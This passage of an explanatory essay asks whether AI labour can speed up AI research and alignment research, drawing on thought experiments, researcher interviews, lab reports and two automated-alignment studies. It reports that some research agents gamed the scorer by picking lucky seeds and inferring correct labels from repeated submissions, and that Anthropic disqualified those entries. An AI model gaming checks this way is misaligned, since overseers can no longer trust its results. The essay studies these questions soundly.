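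A chain of sequential experiments is one possible explanation. In the earlier example of 40 one-day runs, each with two days of thinking, the project takes 120 days. Researchers who thought 50 times more slowly would need 4,040 days, or 34 times as long. Researchers who thought 50 times faster would need 41.6 days, so they would finish only 2.9 times as fast.

The thought experiment excludes this effect by leaving out any benefit AutomatedCorp would get from running its chips for 50 years. Otherwise, AutomatedCorp could spend five of those years on a single run with 50,000 chips. To match that, the real company would have to complete the same run on 2.5 million chips in about five weeks. The thought experiment also leaves out any trouble SlowCorp has in spreading its runs over more chips. It is therefore about the value of researchers, and gives little evidence of how much their experiments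 would delay them.

In one of the best objections in the comments, a commenter proposed a different SlowCorp, whose staff work one four-hour session a year for 50 years and have 200,000 chips. Its researchers work about as many hours as the original's and have the same total computation, but their training runs can last for months between sessions. The commenter expected this version to achieve a lot more. If so, the difference would be due to the extra time for experiments alone.

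Another commenter pointed out that SlowCorp could not finish a normal pretraining run in a week, because labs have adapted their methods to the present balance of people and chips. If SlowCorp had always operated under its own constraints, its frontier runs might finish in a day, and it would have automated much more of its tuning. It would still be slower than today's labs, but by less. This weakens the inference from SlowCorp to AutomatedCorp, since part of SlowCorp's slowness comes from the sudden change.

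Others doubted that small experiments could replace experiments near the frontier. The author replied that an automated lab could aim for a smaller model. Using a thousandth of the training compute would set the lab back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress. At 20 times today's pace, it would make that up in under three months, if its discoveries worked at the smaller scale.

One commenter suggested settling the dispute with simple models of which discoveries depend on which. People who imagine a deep, narrow tree of discoveries expect almost no speedup, while those who imagine a wide tree with many detours expect a large one. The author doubted that such models would add much. The models could matter because the possible speedup depends on the total work and the longest chain of dependent steps, but nobody has measured the shape of the tree.

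### What researchers at AI companies expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024, the interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with every copy thinking 30 times as fast. This would provide 900 times as much thinking. Compute for experiments would grow at its usual rate, and the copies would run on separate chips.

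Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. They expected progress to become roughly 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed their uncertainty.

| Researcher | Speedup of one past project | Overall progress | Experiments' speedup from using smaller scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' worth in 2 years, 30 years' worth in 10 | 5% |
| 2 | 2–10 times | 5 years' worth in 18 months | More than from removing all bugs (1.5–2 times) |
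| 3 | 8–11 times, possibly far more | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' worth in 0.3 years, 10 years' worth in 3 or 4 | Massive |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' worth in 1 year, 10 years' worth in 1 or 2 | 15–20% |

If thinking faster counted the same as having more researchers, a speedup of 2 to 20 times from 900 times the labor would imply a λ between 0.1 and 0.44.

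The researchers disagreed most about small experiments. They agreed that these are limited mainly by the time it takes to code them, so AI copies could run many more. But one warned that some methods work only at scale, and suggested that training on human preferences might not improve GPT-2 even though it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

The interviews don't clearly separate latency from a shortage of chips. One researcher said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, which more chips would relieve. The sample is also small and biased, since it consists of five people recruited through the interviewers' professional networks. They answered before AI agents were doing much research work.

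The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, makes a similar simplification in the forecasting model it released in December 2025. The model combines coding labor and compute to get the rate at which a company runs experiments, then multiplies this by "research taste", the researchers' skill at choosing experiments. Adding coders in parallel has diminishing returns, and a lack of compute limits how much they can help. But the model has no separate limit for experiments that must run one after another, so if these become the bottleneck, it will overestimate the speed of progress.

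### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

Naam's figures for OpenAI, 124 times as many tokens per researcher but only 1.6 times as many experiments, may not be evidence that researchers are waiting for results. The two figures may start from different dates, in which case their ratio means little. OpenAI's September report confirms the general pattern, stating that experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. Its text gives no multiple, so the 1.6 presumably comes from a chart. *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours Everyday Than Human Researchers*, in the Free Press Journal, describes the 124 as growth since December in the typical research employee's output.

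Even exact figures would not measure latency. A researcher who completes 16 experiments a week may have run them all at once or one after another. The count also leaves out the size of each experiment. If agents helped more people start running experiments, the average per active experimenter could stay flat while the total rose. OpenAI says its compute grew significantly in the same period, so some of the increase may have come from extra chips. To measure latency, OpenAI would need to record when each experiment started and ended, and which earlier results it depended on.

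OpenAI's security restrictions provide a better clue. On August 7, it moved work on its Astra model into more secure environments. The following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, but those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. If most had been waiting on a few long chains of experiments, more GPUs would probably have sat idle. But a lab can always find something to run, and OpenAI did not report how useful the replacement experiments were.

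In OpenAI's November survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In a separate question about headcount, the median was 40%. These trades were hypothetical, but researchers who thought compute was the only bottleneck would have been unlikely to give up that much of it.

AI progress has sped up much less than the use of agents has grown. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents' working time per OpenAI researcher had grown 11-fold by October, to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day. OpenAI's own version of Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, though the periods and the versions of the index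 differ. Waiting for experiments could explain some of the gap, but so could a shortage of chips or agents that waste much of their time.

Anthropic may have sped up more. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that METR's evaluators spent three months inside the company. According to Andrew O'Shei (2026) in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, they found that the pace of its overall capabilities progress had doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, while staff informally reported being 12 times as productive. If both figures were accurate, Amdahl's law would imply that about 45% of the work had not sped up at all, and that speeding up the rest further could raise the pace to at most 2.2 times the original. But the staff figure is rough, and the public report omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

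Patel expects automated research to compress much progress into a single year, but O'Shei argues that faster engineers put more pressure on hardware and testing without reducing the latency of experiments. Neither view has been properly tested, because people still direct the work. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam notes that OpenAI's agents completed only 86% of research tasks of under 15 minutes without human help.

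### Ways to shorten the wait

A lab can update an existing model instead of training a new one. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its pretrained models, a measure of how well each predicts text before any further training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Toby Ord suspects that the small difference is partly a measurement artifact.

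If Mowshowitz is right, a lab can make years of progress without a better pretrained model. But OpenAI's pretraining has improved a lot since GPT-5.3, which suggests the company still thought those gains were worth the wait. Updates also need their own training runs, though these can be much shorter.

Other gains need no training. Davidson lists better prompts, better tool use and quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits so that it takes less compute to run. Fine-tuning, a short additional round of training, might be nearly as fast. One researcher Forethought interviewed thought AI workers could produce many more specialized fine-tuned models, because that work is limited more by talent than by compute. Such gains can reach the AI researchers within hours or days. But if they only reduce the compute each AI researcher needs, the lab can run more copies, which still have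 to wait for the same experiments.

Choosing experiments better would reduce the number that must run in sequence. One interviewee suggested that the value of experiments follows a power law, in which a few matter far more than the rest, and that AI workers might pick more of the valuable ones. Another thought that near-perfect choices would not be much better than those competent researchers already make.

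AI workers could also watch every run and stop the bad ones early. Suppose a lab tries ten ideas in sequence, each with a ten-day run, and only the last one works. If the lab can recognize a failure after two days, the sequence takes 28 days instead of 100. Stopping early doesn't shorten the run that works, and as in hyperparameter tuning, it can discard runs that start slowly but would have done well.

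## Is alignment research harder to run in parallel than capability research?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, while capability research aims to make them able to do more. Most estimates of how much AI labor could speed up research treat the two alike. But if extra labor helps capability research more, companies could build powerful systems before they know how to control them.

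### Soares's argument

In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares argued that alignment research is harder to run in parallel than capability research. Differential technological development means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that improve safety. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom.

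Some researchers defend work that advances AI capabilities on the grounds that it advances alignment even more. Soares thinks most such work does more harm than good, and uses a toy model to explain why. In his model, alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help.

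In this model, the total work W is 1,000 person-years and the longest chain D is 25 years. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the chain. Research that brings AGI two years closer leaves only 24 years, which makes the task impossible even if that research also completes all 900 divisible person-years.

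The argument has four premises:

1. Some alignment work has to happen in sequence. Soares's examples are building a theory of how minds work and finding the right concepts for thinking about them. He compares this to general relativity, which he thinks needed one researcher to spend years rethinking the basics. Fields also tend to grow up around slightly wrong ideas that a later generation has to replace. If alignment needs three such replacements, even a huge field could hardly manage them in five years.
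2. Other alignment work divides easily. For example, an army of researchers could study the behavior of an existing AI system.
3. Little calendar time will remain once AGI is close. Soares expects a handful of years at most, because several groups will make the same discoveries, security is poor and excited people will talk themselves into going ahead.
4. Research that advances both fields mostly completes divisible alignment work, and it uses up calendar time that the sequential work needs.

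Soares anticipates the reply that alignment will attract far more talent and money once there is a misaligned AI to study. He answers that this would add researcher-years but few calendar years. The numbers in the model are only illustrative, though he considers 25 years optimistic.

The steps in Soares's chain are advances in someone's understanding, not training runs, so faster thinking could shorten the time they take. An AI researcher that thought 50 times as fast as a person could do 25 years of thinking in six months. But that helps only if AI can do this kind of conceptual work and people can tell whether the work is right.

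### Replies to Soares

One commenter pointed out that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually sequential, and that engineering can absorb many people at once, as it did in wartime. Another answered that alignment is still at the theory stage because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle, and that large numbers of engineers could help once someone works that out.

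Others doubted that alignment needs a full theory. A "craft" of alignment, meaning methods that work without such a theory, might be good enough to align AI about as capable as people. Those systems could then help improve the craft before anyone built more capable ones. This plan depends on AI improving slowly enough, or on developers agreeing to wait.

The model also leaves out the sequential steps in capability research. One commenter noted that if there are many such steps, only work on them brings AGI much closer. Speeding up the parallel parts of both fields would then take little time away from alignment. The commenter guessed that Soares expects few sequential steps to remain in capability research. Trammell's article for Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt that expectation, since its limit on useful parallel work applies to capability research too.

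Some alignment work may also need more capable models, which capability research provides. A commenter gave an example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. People can't make sense of the patterns learned by small networks trained on handwritten digits, but they can understand most of those in deeper networks trained on photographs.

Another commenter noted that prioritizing sequential work assumes someone can tell which work is sequential. If researchers find that out only by doing divisible work first, the distinction is less useful. Nobody in the discussion had measured how well alignment research can be divided, but two later studies with AI agents give some evidence.

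### Nine agents on weak-to-strong supervision

In weak-to-strong supervision, researchers train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments, as a stand-in for people supervising future AI smarter than themselves. The score, called performance gap recovered, is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and correct labels would give 80%, a strong model that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

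In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The copies had separate workspaces but shared findings on a forum and exchanged code. They trained small models, so each run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer.

| Method | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four published methods, tuned by two researchers over seven days | Chat | 0.23 |
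| Best method from nine agents over five days | Chat | 0.97 |
| The agents' best method | Math | 0.94 |
| The agents' best method | Coding | 0.47 |
| The agents' second-best method | Math | 0.75 |

The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. They had an advantage over the two researchers, who only tuned existing methods. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some used this to pick lucky random seeds, or to work out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking the score. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company detected and disqualified such entries.

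Each agent in the main experiment had a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, as copies of one model tend to do, and made much less progress. They still scored almost three times as high as the human baseline.

In smaller tests during development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse with them. One reason was that many ideas sounded good but failed, and agents that had committed to them could not change course after early results. So even on this problem, choosing experiments before seeing earlier results made the agents less effective.

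Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Their experiment used nine agents for five days, so it doesn't test this. A search lasting a few hours would have time for only a few two-hour runs in sequence.

One of the agents' leading methods also did not carry over to a production model. When Wen's team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, the 0.5-point gain was within the noise. The team attributed this to how it had extracted the model's preferences, but also noted that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

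### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on ten problems that public benchmarks already measure. These were deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

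For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and submitted the model to a separate program for scoring. The agent then posted the result where the others could read it.

The score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

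(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. The scoring program also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's math, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, these methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

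For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for six researchers' methods.

Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the people submitted an idea once and could not improve it after seeing results. The agents' figure is also biased upward, because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores. The 28 people may not have included the strongest alignment researchers. The comparison mostly shows the value of repeatedly testing and revising an idea.

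The five agents tried about 150 methods in a search, or roughly 30 each, so the longest chain was probably around 30 experiments. The agents also seem to have learned from one another. In a test on sycophancy, they closed 23.3% of the gap with the shared forum and 17.1% without it. In another test, removing the initial literature review cut the result from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be partly chance.

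Starting from a human researcher's idea did not help, nor did giving five agents five different human ideas, although varied starting points helped a lot in the weak-to-strong study. One possible reason is that the literature already contained good approaches to these failures. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one published technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Problems that a known technique can solve don't test whether agents can work through a long chain of new concepts.

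The team also ran an early test on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the gap. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But the test covered only the same ten failures, and the agent was optimizing the same score that the team reported.

An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better.

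### Problems without a score

Both studies use problems chosen because a computer can score them quickly. A score lets agents learn from each experiment without waiting for a person, and lets researchers pick the best of many attempts. Chen's team adds that such problems are safer to automate, because success doesn't depend on human judgment that might miss an agent's mistakes.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call tasks "crisp" if they have clear criteria for success and "fuzzy" if they don't. They argue that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment than in capability research. A lab can measure whether a new training method makes a model better at coding, but it can't safely release a possibly dangerous model to see whether it causes harm. It has to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge what the results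 imply.

Parallel labor helps less with such tasks. A thousand agents can propose a thousand arguments that a model is safe, but this helps only if someone can recognize the best one. Bowkis's team at the UK's AI Security Institute worries that people would pick the most convincing argument, whose errors are the hardest to spot.

More evidence also does not always make a conclusion safer. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten share a false assumption that hides the flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%, and a thousand more studies with that assumption would not bring it below 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to be especially prone to such shared errors, because the agents share weights and training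 data.

In most sciences, later work eventually corrects such mistakes. Alignment researchers may not get that chance if a mistaken safety assessment leads a company to release a dangerous system.

People may also struggle to read what the agents produce. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of three research runs at the AI safety organization Arcadia Impact, reports that each run produced a couple of hundred code submissions full of jargon. Researchers who looked through them often formed wrong impressions.

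Even measurable failures could become slow to study. Chen's team warns that some may appear only when an agent works for days, so alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities. If each test took three days instead of half an hour, 30 tests run in sequence would take three months. Capability research also has slow experiments, including three-month training runs, so slow tests alone don't show that alignment's sequential experiments take longer overall.

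Progress on crisp problems might eventually help with fuzzy ones. Joe Carlsmith proposes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that automated researchers could first improve the methods for evaluating other alignment work. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong supervision could help train agents for fuzzier tasks. Neither study tested this.

### Would slowing AI development help?

If alignment depends on a long chain of ideas, a slowdown gives researchers time to develop those ideas in sequence, which extra money and staff can't provide. It also gives people time to check the agents' work, which matters most where nobody can score it automatically. Soares's post is about researchers' individual choices, but the same reasoning supports a slowdown across the industry.

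The case against slowing down is strongest if most alignment problems are like the ten failures. Agents made progress on those within days, so more agents and chips could provide most of what a year's delay would add. A slowdown could also postpone the models that alignment researchers need to study. One of Soares's critics added that people reason poorly from first principles without feedback from experiments, in which case extra years of theory might achieve little.

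A company could partly answer this objection by pausing after it has built a model worth studying. How much the pause helped would depend on what was slowing the research. In a month, fast AI researchers could do years of thinking but could run only ten three-day experiments in a row.

Another commenter argued for protecting the period between understanding roughly how AGI will work and building strong superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The commenter guessed that each doubling of this period could be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future, and argued that slowing down too early could backfire because keeping today's systems close to what is technically possible might lengthen the period. One skeptic asked why capability research by safety-minded people would not bring the understanding and the superintelligence forward equally, and another thought people would probably build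 superintelligence before they understood how it worked.
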